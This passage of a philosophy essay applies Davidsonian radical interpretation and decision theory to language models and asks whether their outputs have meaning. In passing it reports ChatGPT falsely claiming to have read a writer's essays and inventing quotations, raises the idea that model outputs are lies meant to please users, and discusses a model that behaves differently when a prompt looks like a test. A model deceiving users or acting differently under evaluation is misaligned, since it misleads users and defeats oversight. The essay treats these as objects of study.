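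Such pairs follow a general pattern. If P and U fit an agent's preferences, and a logical truth has utility 0, then so do P′ and U′:

> P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (1 + *c*U(*X*))
>
> U′(*X*) = *a*U(*X*) / (1 + *c*U(*X*))

Here *a* is any positive number and only changes the unit of utility. The number *c* shifts probability between good and bad propositions, and it can be anything that keeps 1 + *c*U(*X*) above 0 for every proposition *X* the agent ranks. In both the coin and weather examples *a* is 1, while *c* is ½ for the coin and ¼ for the weather. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the weighted utilities add up to 0. The ranking stays the same, because U′ is higher whenever U is higher.

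The preferences fix a single set of probabilities only if *c* has to be 0. A positive *c* is impossible if some propositions are bad enough to make 1 + *c*U(*X*) negative, and a negative *c* is impossible if some are good enough. The agent's utilities must therefore have no limit in either direction. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention this remedy, but only for utilities without an upper limit, which would still allow a positive *c*. They doubt that people's desires are like this, or that having beliefs should require it. Unlimited utilities also cause trouble in the St Petersburg paradox, where an agent should pay any price to play a game whose possible prizes keep doubling.

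A probability can change by *c* × P(*X*) × U(*X*). In the weather example, *c* must lie between −½ and ½, so the probability of sun could be anything between 0 and 0.6. The probability of cloud is 0.4 on every account, because Dano does not care whether it is cloudy.

Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory leaves an agent's probabilities and utilities less determined than Ramsey's does, and he welcomed this. An interpreter can offset a change in the utilities she assigns by changing the probabilities, just as Davidson already allowed her to offset a change in meanings by changing the beliefs she attributes.

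### Three ways for a decision theory to fail

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the gap is much more serious. They assume that there is a fact about what a woman called Karla believes, and ask whether an interpreter could discover it with the help of decision theory. Their interpreter knows more than Davidson's, since she has all the physical facts about Karla and her surroundings. They argue that every existing theory has at least one of three faults:

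1. It leaves open which of several conflicting accounts of Karla's beliefs is correct (underdetermination).
2. It makes demands that no ordinary person meets (inapplicability).
3. It needs information that the interpreter cannot get from the physical facts (inaccessibility).

Under Jeffrey's theory, Karla's preferences leave open what she believes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two propositions: that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. Karla may well think the second more likely, but they argue that her preferences do not show this.

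The example is not quite right, because if Karla cares about her career and not about where it snows, the two propositions have the same utility. Changing *c* then multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order. The interpreter can find out which she thinks more likely as Davidson described, by seeing which she would least like to be false. The order can change only if she values the propositions differently, for instance because she lives in London and hates driving in snow, and even then only if *c* can be large enough. But the weather example shows that such reversals do occur, so the general complaint is still correct.

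Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that the gap affects meanings as well as beliefs. Suppose that to hold a sentence true is to give it a probability above 0.5. On one account Karla gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and on another she gives them 0.4 and 0.6. She holds a different sentence true on each account, so an interpreter who tries to assign meanings that make the sentences she holds true actually true may assign different meanings on each. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, and the physical facts don't seem to settle where it lies.

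This is probably a smaller problem for Davidson's account of meaning than for his account of belief. His interpreter starts with sentences about things in plain view. When the horse is eating in front of him, Dano is almost certain that "Seta dun" is true, and under the formula that probability can change very little unless the sentence's truth matters a great deal to him. If he is completely certain, it cannot change at all. The problem is greater for words whose meaning depends on what a speaker counts as evidence, since the probability of one sentence given another can differ between accounts of the same speaker.

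The statistician Leonard Savage published a theory in 1954 that does fix a single set of probabilities. He treated an act as a rule that gives a consequence for each state the world might be in, and he required the agent to have preferences among all such acts. These include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One would have to give Karla a dry picnic even in the states where it pours all day. In 2018 Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two is too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, there would have to be an act with the same consequence whether that happens or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

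On Savage's theory, Karla could have beliefs only if she had preferences among acts that nobody could perform and that she herself thinks impossible. Davidson's interpreter could show her sentences describing such acts, but she might have no preference between them. Savage's theory also requires some information that the interpreter can't get. The theorist chooses how to divide the world into states and acts, and the interpreter has no way of knowing whether Karla divides it the same way.

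In 1999 James Joyce, for example, added to Jeffrey's theory facts about which of two propositions the agent believes more strongly. Together with the agent's preferences, these facts determine the probabilities. But Joyce did not think that anyone could derive these facts from preferences, so an interpreter would already have to know part of what she is trying to find out.

In 1998 Richard Bradley added preferences between sentences with "if" to the evidence. Karla might prefer to learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine, rather than that if there is beef there will be beer. We can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no choice that would reveal her preference between the two "if" sentences. Davidson's interpreter could ask Karla which sentence she would rather have true, but the interpreter would first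 have to know which word means "if". The interpreter's test for "not both" identifies only words that make the truth of a compound depend solely on the truth of its parts, and Bradley's "if" is not such a word. Davidson might answer that the interpreter can guess which word it is and keep the guess if the whole theory then works, as she does with other words. But then his method would no longer establish all the numbers before the meanings.

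Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect a better theory, though they do not claim that one is impossible. A theory that covers ordinary people can assume little about them, and their preferences then fix only the product of probability and utility for each proposition. Stronger assumptions either exclude those people or rely on what the interpreter has yet to discover.

### Agents who care only about their surroundings

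Williams found a more extreme failure. In a 2015 interview on the nature of representation, he starts from the view that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever makes sense of the person's actions given the evidence. He then constructs an interpretation on which people think the universe is empty outside their "bubble", the nearby region they can perceive and affect. In *Representational Scepticism* (2016), he develops the argument from a sketch Lewis published in 1984 against a version of Lewis's own view. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the agent in these interpretations as giving very low probabilities to events outside the bubble and not caring about them.

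Suppose Nadia posts medicine to her brother overseas. We would say that she wants him to get well. On a bubble interpretation, she wants the parcel to drop into the postbox and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. If a clerk tells her that the route is closed, she takes the parcel home. A bubble interpreter can say that she wants to post parcels only when no clerk has told her the route is closed. Nadia can respond to distant events only through signs that reach her, so the interpreter can always try to say that her desires are about those signs.

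The preferences Davidson uses make this harder. Nadia would presumably rather have "My brother is well" be true than false, even if she will never hear from him again. A bubble interpreter would have to find a local meaning for that sentence and for everything else she says about distant places. Davidson could also appeal to charity, since someone who thinks nothing exists beyond her street is wrong about nearly everything. Both replies go beyond the requirement that her choices fit her beliefs and desires.

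### Elliott's defence of Lewis

*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), which shares its title with Lepore and Ludwig's reply to Stoutland, makes the best case for the other side. It defends Lewis, whose version of radical interpretation allowed the interpreter much wider evidence than Davidson's did. Elliott argues that critics wrongly attribute to Lewis the project of using a theorem to derive people's beliefs and desires from their preferences.

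Jeffrey's theory requires less than the theorem does. The theorem assumes more propositions than any language has sentences, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note in objecting to Davidson. But someone with a short list of preferences can conform to the theory without meeting all the theorem's conditions, and Elliott sees no reason why having beliefs should require meeting them. Lewis also expected people to be only roughly rational. He thought everyday psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality" and leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

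This answers the charge of inapplicability. Karla can have beliefs without ranking impossible acts, and the interpreter can look for an account that makes reasonable sense of her instead of one that makes her perfect. Davidson could say much the same, since Dano's interpreter accepted an account that fit 39 of Dano's 40 responses. But Davidson would have to treat the theorem as an ideal case and no longer as a way of calculating Dano's beliefs.

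Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's charge of inaccessibility is that an interpreter cannot understand a choice until she knows what the agent thought the options were. Elliott replies that she need not settle one part of the agent's mind before the others, and can work out the options and the beliefs together. He considers Williams's example of an agent who is always certain that she can do only one thing. Whatever such an agent does is trivially her best option, so choices alone can never rule out the interpretation that someone is like this. But that certainty would be unreasonable for someone who has had an ordinary life, and Elliott thinks the interpreter can usually reject the interpretation for that reason.

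He also doubts that an interpreter can read preferences directly from choices. Karl is cycling along a path with two lanes when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he could not change lanes. But he would have to learn this, and he might then suppose that the other cyclist could not change lanes either. In that case he would stop, although he actually prefers carrying on. Similarly, according to Harnay and Rème, Davidson wondered whether his experiments were themselves changing people's preferences.

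Elliott thinks we should ask how Karl would act if he had received different evidence, because two accounts that match on what he does now may differ on what he would do after learning something new. This test excludes many bad interpretations, but it does not separate the two accounts of Dano and the weather. If Dano learns that it will not rain, we remove rain from both accounts and scale up the remaining probabilities. He still prefers sun to cloud on both, though he still thinks cloud more likely on A and sun more likely on B. More generally, if P and U are related to P′ and U′ by the formula above, and the agent updates his probabilities on new evidence in the standard way, the two pairs give the same preferences whatever he learns.

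Elliott agrees that preferences do not in general determine probabilities and utilities, and says that Lewis knew this. Lewis chose between accounts that fit the preferences equally well by using principles of humanity, which resemble Grandy's and favour attitudes that would be reasonable given the agent's life. If Dano has seen the coin land heads about half the time, the principles favour the account on which he thinks it is fair over the one on which he gives heads a probability of 0.75. They also exclude the backwards reading on which he wants his horse to starve.

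Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would need to know how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she had it. Elliott again replies that the interpreter can work these out together with everything else. That seems right but incomplete, because reasonable people can disagree when they have the same evidence. If one of Karla's friends could sensibly give her a 50 per cent chance of a successful career and another 60 per cent, the interpreter cannot use the principles of humanity to tell which figure is hers. The principles therefore reduce the underdetermination without removing it. What remains matters less to Lewis and Davidson than to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who allow an account to be vague only where Karla's own attitudes are.

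Elliott cites Williams's bubble argument as a reason why Lewis needed principles of humanity, but gives no detailed reply to it. A reply is not hard to construct. Lewis held that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and a basic desire for parcels to drop into postboxes is not much more intelligible. Nadia has also spent years receiving letters and visitors from elsewhere, so it would be unreasonable of her to think that nothing exists beyond her street. The interpreter can therefore reject the bubble interpretation even if it fits every choice Nadia would ever make, but only by relying on a standard of what is reasonable to believe and want that did not come from those choices.

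## Interpreting a language model from its outputs

An interpreter can reject the bubble reading of Nadia because she has lived a human life, which a language model has not. A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. They usually train it further to give responses that people rate highly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind.

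Davidson's radical interpreter cannot assume in advance which language a speaker is using, whereas most users simply read a language model's output, which looks like English, as English. Davidson's method also needs a speaker who steadily holds sentences true, surroundings that speaker and interpreter share, and actions that reveal preferences.

### Whether a model holds sentences true

A model is easy to study in one respect, because the interpreter can ask it as many questions as she likes and can often look up the exact probability it gives to "yes" as its next word. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Qwen3-32b on questions such as "Is it true that humans are conscious?" and on negated versions of them. When a model gave "yes" a high probability for a question, it tended to give "yes" a low probability for the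 negated version, and vice versa. An interpreter who did not know the word "not" could begin to identify it from this pattern, as she would identify a particle in Dano's speech.

Rewording a question causes more trouble. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions, two factual and two mathematical. They used a small OpenAI model to write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those too close to the original wording, and ran two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the question. When people examined about 1,250 pairs of originals and paraphrases, agreement that both questions asked the same thing was between 92 and 98 per cent. The researchers also switched off the randomness in the models' word choice, so that any change in the answers came from the wording. They graded answers to the factual questions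 as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The table gives some of the results, rounded to whole percentages. SimpleQA has short factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

| Model and question set | Correct on the original wording | Correct by majority across wordings | Original grade differs from majority grade | Wordings receive at least two different grades |
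| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38 | 38 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76 | 75 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94 | 94 | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 17 | 17 | 23 | 39 |

Rewording the questions hardly changes a model's overall score, because the model gains about as many correct answers as it loses. But GPT-4.1's grade depended on the wording for three in ten SimpleQA questions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones, and models were more consistent when they wrote out their reasoning first, but neither eliminated the problem. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the study appeared, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current models.

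When a model's answer changes with the wording, a radical interpreter cannot immediately conclude that it has no settled view. A paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, and she does not yet know what any of the sentences mean. If Kurt accepted one sentence and rejected another in the same circumstances, she would normally infer that they differed in meaning, and she could infer the same about the model's two wordings. But her axioms have to cover every sentence, so this only works if the changes follow a rule that the axioms can state. Otherwise it is better for her to treat the stray answers as mistakes, like Dano's nod about the empty bucket, as long as there are few of them. There are probably few for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, but Qwen3 1.7B seems to give too many on TruthfulQA for her to say that it holds the sentences true.

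Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, count a model as having the knowledge if it gets at least one wording right, and suggest that it merely fails to retrieve that knowledge reliably. This is generous, since guessing several times also raises the chance of being right at least once.

Other statements in a conversation can shift an answer too. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a stable belief survives alongside whatever else the believer does not reject. To score a statement that a model believes, they pair it with each other statement the model does not disbelieve, and find the share of these that leave its probability above a threshold. Across 12 open models, typical scores were 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for statements about what words mean and 0.71 for medical statements.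 They calculated the scores from activity inside the models, which Davidson's interpreter may not use, but they also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among statements that a model believed about equally strongly, those with lower scores moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

A model's assent has some structure, and the interpreter can find out which parts of it are stable if she records the conversation as well as the sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one that plays chess with you on Tuesday never had the aims of the one that wrote your poem on Monday. The second is that a stable goal, such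 as pleasing the user, may lie behind the changing answers, and the outputs are often lies. The first reply gives the interpreter many short-lived speakers, though she can restart any of them from the same prompt. The second is worse for her, because she has to assume that a speaker is mostly sincere before she can learn anything from what he accepts.

### Surroundings, choices and a language already in use

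Kurt's "Es regnet" was a good first example because the interpreter could see the rain. A model that handles only text cannot respond to rain itself. It shares only the conversation with the interpreter, so if she looks for the nearest common cause of their responses, as Davidson recommended, she finds the words on the screen.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related point in 2020 with a story about a highly intelligent octopus that taps the cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander describes a catapult she has invented, Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot connect her words with any catapult, because it has never had contact with the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that cats cause people to write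 about cats and that this writing shapes the model, so a causal path leads from cats to the model. That is true, but the same path runs through keyboards, cameras and the habits of people who like writing about cats, so the path alone does not single out cats as what the model's words refer to.

The difficulty shrinks when a model receives pictures as well as text, as many now do. Some of these models also control robots. In 2023, Google's PaLM-E could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up on request. An interpreter could show such a system a horse with its head in a bucket, then the empty bucket, and see whether its answer changed.

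Language models' choices are also easier to find than they were. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, in which a model plans a programming task, writes the code, runs tests and revises the plan when a test fails. If an agent rewrites a function three times and stops when the test passes, we naturally explain this by saying it wanted the test to pass and believed the earlier versions were faulty. They also cite bargaining-game experiments in which GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share of the money if it had previously played the person making the offer.

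They have three reservations: users set an agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training produces a patchwork of tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than a single set of aims. The first seems weak, since employees also take their goals from other people. The second depends on the design, because developers can let an agent keep notes between sessions. The third matters more for Davidson's later method, which needs a single ranking of sentences from best to worst. If rewording the prompt changes the ranking, the interpreter has no stable utilities to calculate.

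The remaining condition is the oddest to apply, because people assume that a chatbot uses a familiar language. They have good reason to, since the developers trained it on that language, but Davidson's interpreter may not use facts about the model's history. Without them, she has less evidence than she had with Dano, who nodded and pointed. A text-only model's "yes" is one more word to interpret, and she can check her interpretation only against further words.

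Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the community's writing had all the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as a model trained on English. So no one could tell from the outputs which language the model was using.

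How much this proves depends on the details of English\*. It might only reassign the references of English words without changing the truth conditions of sentences. A Parisian's behaviour is compatible with such a reassignment too, and Davidson accepted that result. If the truth conditions do differ, people writing about different things could produce the same texts only by an astonishing coincidence. Speakers of English\* would still reveal the difference by what they reached for when they asked for salt, but a text-only model has no such behaviour to observe.

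### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not stop at saying that an interpreter would find it hard to discover what a model's outputs mean. They argue that there is nothing to discover:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

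Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for premise 1 with ambiguity. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, although her sentence is true on the reading her listeners would naturally give it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helped determine what she said.

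They extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and then to every word. The same marks and sounds could belong to countless languages, so something has to connect each use to one of them. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention settles whether she is speaking British English about a car or Canadian English about footwear. She need not be conscious of the intention. It is enough that a thought about the car explains why she spoke.

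They base their case for premise 2 on how models work. A model breaks text into tokens, many of which are not meaningful units, and converts them into lists of numbers. The same kind of program can process protein sequences, and they argue that nothing in it marks the numbers as standing for words. A language model's training rewards it for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to do that. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way for the animal and the sports equipment.

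That last claim is correct only about the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a model then updates the numbers for each token over many layers, based on the tokens before it, so "bat" can end up with different numbers in a passage about caves and in one about cricket. The outputs reflect this, and after a few lines about a bat in a cave, a model will bring up wings and not batting averages. This may fall short of an intention, but it partly fills the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye wanted intentions to play. An interpretivist would also object that whether a model has intentions depends on whether they make sense of its behaviour, and not on its internal workings, as the argument assumes.

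Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that a model's outputs seem meaningful, but compare them to the trail of an ant that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, which gives it what they call ersatz meaning. This pretence is often useful with a model. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, we learn more by taking "bat" to mean the animal. They hold that this reading is more useful than the alternative, but that neither is correct. The comparison with the ant seems strained, because an ant that happened to spell out a sentence about a bat would not go on to spell out another about how bats find their way in the dark, as a model can.

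### Meaning borrowed from the existing language

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, but they reject premise 1, even for people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says that rats do. He loses the point because what he said was false, even though he never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm". A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

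Stone and Stojnić argue that which word a person produces depends on the mental process that selected it and on a chain of earlier uses going back to the word's coining. The word then has its ordinary meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind. On their view, language models also select words that they picked up from people's writing, so their outputs contain English words with English meanings. They compare a language model to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it has no intention of following the rules.

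Stone and Stojnić make a similar argument about pronouns, using a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though a charitable listener has every reason to take "her" to be Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English, not the speaker's intention, determines whom the pronoun refers to. If they are right, an interpreter who relied only on charity would get the sentence wrong.

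They also argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg received assurances from ChatGPT that it was reading her essays, "every word", followed by quotations of lines she had not written. Calling those outputs false treats them as having meaning. This argument is less persuasive than the one from slips of the tongue, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the outputs are false on the ersatz meaning we give them. But they can also answer the argument from slips, because the contestant had intentions about nearly all his other words, and a single slip does not show that words could keep their meanings if nobody intended any of them.

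Others appeal more directly to the history of words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved incompleteness. She can refer to Peano because she picked up the name from people who use it for him, and a model picks up names from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's observation that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

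Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), appeals to design instead of this intention. Developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them, and he argues that this keeps a name attached to its bearer without the model intending anything. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words exactly as people do, since people can look at a beach ball and call it red. He also thinks that models' words can have meaning without this. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. A person can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" in this way, knowing which word is the noun and which the verb, without knowing that it means that the dog barks, and the words still have their meaning. Dust that settled in the same shape would not be words. Green holds that models are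 sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so their outputs consist of real words. His argument applies to words like "every" and "not" as well as to names.

Koch has since defended his account against Green's. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that models do not belong to the chains of people who pass names on, but that their outputs can have meaning through the intentions behind their design.

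Green's proposal assumes the least, but sensitivity to grammar seems too little to support it. English\* has the same grammar as English, so grammar cannot show which of the two languages a model's words belong to. The obvious answer is that they belong to English because the model learned them from English texts, which brings back something like Koch's chain. On all these defences, the outputs get their meaning from where the words came from. If one of them is right, a person could know what a model's sentence means without observing anything else the model does. Green emphasises, as do Stone and Stojnić, that whether the model itself means anything by the sentence would be a separate question.

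### Names that a model invents

A newly invented name has no earlier uses to take its meaning from. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use such names to test the idea that models, like libraries and photocopiers, pass on meaning without creating any.

Lederman and Mahowald first argue that copying can produce new meaningful sentences. If a photocopier runs by accident and reproduces the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the copy is still about Shakespeare. Suppose a simple program replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data and produces "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it is meaningful because the program copies the words and reliably preserves the structure that holds them together. They think a language model does something similar on a larger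 scale. It produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so it cannot have copied the reference. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

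People might supply the reference in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- The people who rate a model's responses during training might do it. But models that have not had this training can probably perform the task well enough too.
- The developers might, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer.
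- The user who writes the prompt might. But the same prompt could come from a random process.
- The reader might, which they think is the most promising suggestion. But if frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from the croak, and it still would not be an English word.

If the model has intentions, it can name Robespierre as anyone else would, and the puzzle disappears. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretivists can readily accept that it has them. For interpretivists, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these explain its behaviour well, by yielding predictions that are accurate, cover many circumstances and are easy to derive. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain this from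 the model's internal numbers, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, and this explanation predicts much of the same output. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence, though not proof, that models have beliefs. They accept that enough inconsistency would defeat it, so the figures on rewording bear directly on their argument.

Davidson's interpreter could handle "Marion Starlight" just as she handled Dano's name for the cat. Without needing to know where the name came from, she would propose the axiom that it refers to Robespierre, check that the sentences she has seen come out true under that axiom, and use the axiom to predict new outputs. The model should output "yes" when she asks whether Marion Starlight came from Arras, and "no" when she asks whether Starlight outlived Napoleon.

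Stone and Stojnić think that the name refers to Robespierre even without any intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and produces the same description, but who is trying to describe Barras, another figure of the period, and has misremembered his story. They think the friend's text is still about Robespierre. But by Grandy's principle of humanity, an interpreter who learned of the mistake could say that the friend was talking about Barras and had his facts wrong, just as Paul was talking about the man with water in his martini glass. In other cases, Stone and Stojnić can separate what a speaker has in mind from what his words conventionally mean. That is harder here because the friend has just made up the name, and it is unclear what would give it a meaning apart from what he has in mind.

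### Real belief and quasi-belief

Many people would accept that we can predict a model's outputs by attributing beliefs to it, but still deny that it believes anything. They can use the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has it. Chalmers's notion uses the interpretivist's test without claiming that passing it is enough for real belief.

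Goldstein and Levinstein describe a rival view, which they call representationalism, that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They conclude that language models do have internal states that represent the world, but that the evidence on whether models act from stable goals is inconclusive. This uncertainty may be a reason to attribute only quasi-beliefs to models, since someone can do that without settling whether models have stable goals.

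Quasi-belief is less permissive than ersatz meaning. With ersatz meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye let the reader choose whichever reading benefits her most, and she cannot misunderstand the output because there is nothing to misunderstand. But she can be wrong about a quasi-belief, because it has to fit whatever else the model outputs or would output. For example, she is mistaken if she credits a model with the quasi-belief that Lu teaches at Oxford when its outputs regularly place Lu's office at Harvard. An interpreter can therefore investigate what a model means by a word, in this qualified sense, without first deciding whether it really means anything.

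### What "safe" means after 1,000 prompts

Suppose an interpreter wants to know what a model means by "safe". She writes 1,000 short descriptions of products and plans and asks the model whether each one is safe. In every case, the model's answer matches the one careful people give.

This rules out many rival meanings. Suppose the model uses the word with a meaning that gives a different answer from ours for a fraction *f* of descriptions like hers. If she chose her 1,000 descriptions at random, the chance that none of them reveals the difference is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰. When *f* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. When *f* is 0.1 per cent, it is 37 per cent. So she can be confident that there is no common difference, but she could easily miss a rare one. The calculation also doesn't cover kinds of case that she left out.

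| Candidate meaning of "safe" | Why it fits all 1,000 answers | A prompt that would separate it from ours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unlikely to cause serious harm within a week | her examples of harm were falls, fires and poisonings | a paint whose fumes cause cancer twenty years later |
| approved by an inspector | the inspectors in her examples were always right | an approved ladder with a hidden crack |
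| unlikely to cause serious harm, or described in more than 500 words | all her descriptions were short | a long description of a dangerous plan |
| unlikely to cause serious harm, and everything is identical with itself | the added clause is always true | none |

She can test the first three. Suppose she asks whether the paint is safe and the model answers "yes". It may use "safe" only for the near future, or it may have no information that the fumes cause cancer. The wording of the question may also have affected the answer, as it did for many questions in the paraphrase study. She should ask in several different ways whether the fumes cause cancer and whether the paint is safe. If the model keeps answering "yes" to both, her account of the word is probably wrong.

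An interpretation that is harder to rule out is that "safe" means what we mean by it when a prompt looks like a test, and something else when it does not. Some prompt would expose this, but the interpreter has to write one that does not look like a test, and she may be unable to tell whether she has succeeded. This is not a problem in principle for Davidson, since what the model would output does differ between the two cases, but it is a practical problem for anyone who plans to rely on the model's answers.

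The clause about identity is the kind of added clause that Foster used against Davidson, and no prompt she writes will expose it. Someone who only wants to know what the model will label as safe, or what it will do with the label, can ignore this candidate.

But she wanted to know what the word means, and that is harder to work out here than it was with "dort", where she could rely on her similarity to French speakers. A model has never climbed a ladder or worried about one. It learned the word from people who have, which may be a reason to think the word means the same when the model uses it, but that reason comes from the model's history and not from its answers.

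### Contents that English may lack

We can state every candidate in the table in English. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take seriously the possibility that an AI system's words have contents that our languages have no expression for. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever think that training data, error signals and other features of a system's design can help to fix what its states are about. These differ from anything that shaped human words, so the resulting contents may differ too.

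One of their principles allows a system to denote the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this would give the wrong result for shared names. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has encoded under "Muhammad", then on this principle a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. An interpreter would avoid this result by checking whose score the output matched, though this method helps less when she has no word for what the outputs match.

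Suppose the model had agreed with us on only 988 of the 1,000 descriptions, and its other 12 answers stayed the same however she reworded the questions. She can see nothing that the 12 have in common, but a statistician finds a forty-factor formula that fits all 1,000 answers and correctly predicts the model's answers to hundreds of new descriptions, including more of the odd ones. She could count the odd answers as mistakes about safety, but charity allows only mistakes that she can explain. She cannot explain these, whereas the formula predicts them.

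She could instead add a word to her own language, such as "frane", as she might have added "to slerth", and write that the model's "safe" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is frane. Her T-sentence would be true, and she could apply it, slowly, by using the formula. But she would have little idea why being frane mattered, or why anything would classify things that way. She can make sense of one such word because she understands the thousands of words around it. If most of the model's vocabulary were like this, she could not have told that the 12 answers had anything to do with safety, or even that they were answers.

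## What internal and historical facts add to behaviour

An interpreter who has run out of useful questions to ask a language model could examine its internal workings or find out how its developers trained it. If Davidson was right that behaviour settles every fact about meaning, this could only save her time, because no discovery could correct a theory that already fits everything the model does and would do. However, several philosophers have described speakers who behave exactly as we do but do not seem to mean or think anything.

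### The puppet and the look-up table

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds an enormous but finite list of what a typical person with a given past would do in response to each stimulation, so the body behaves just as a person would. Peacocke judged that it has no beliefs or desires. If he was right, Davidson's second premise is false, because what a speaker thinks and means depends partly on something that no behaviour could reveal. The premise that meaning is public could still be true, since anyone could look inside the skull and find that the brain is missing.

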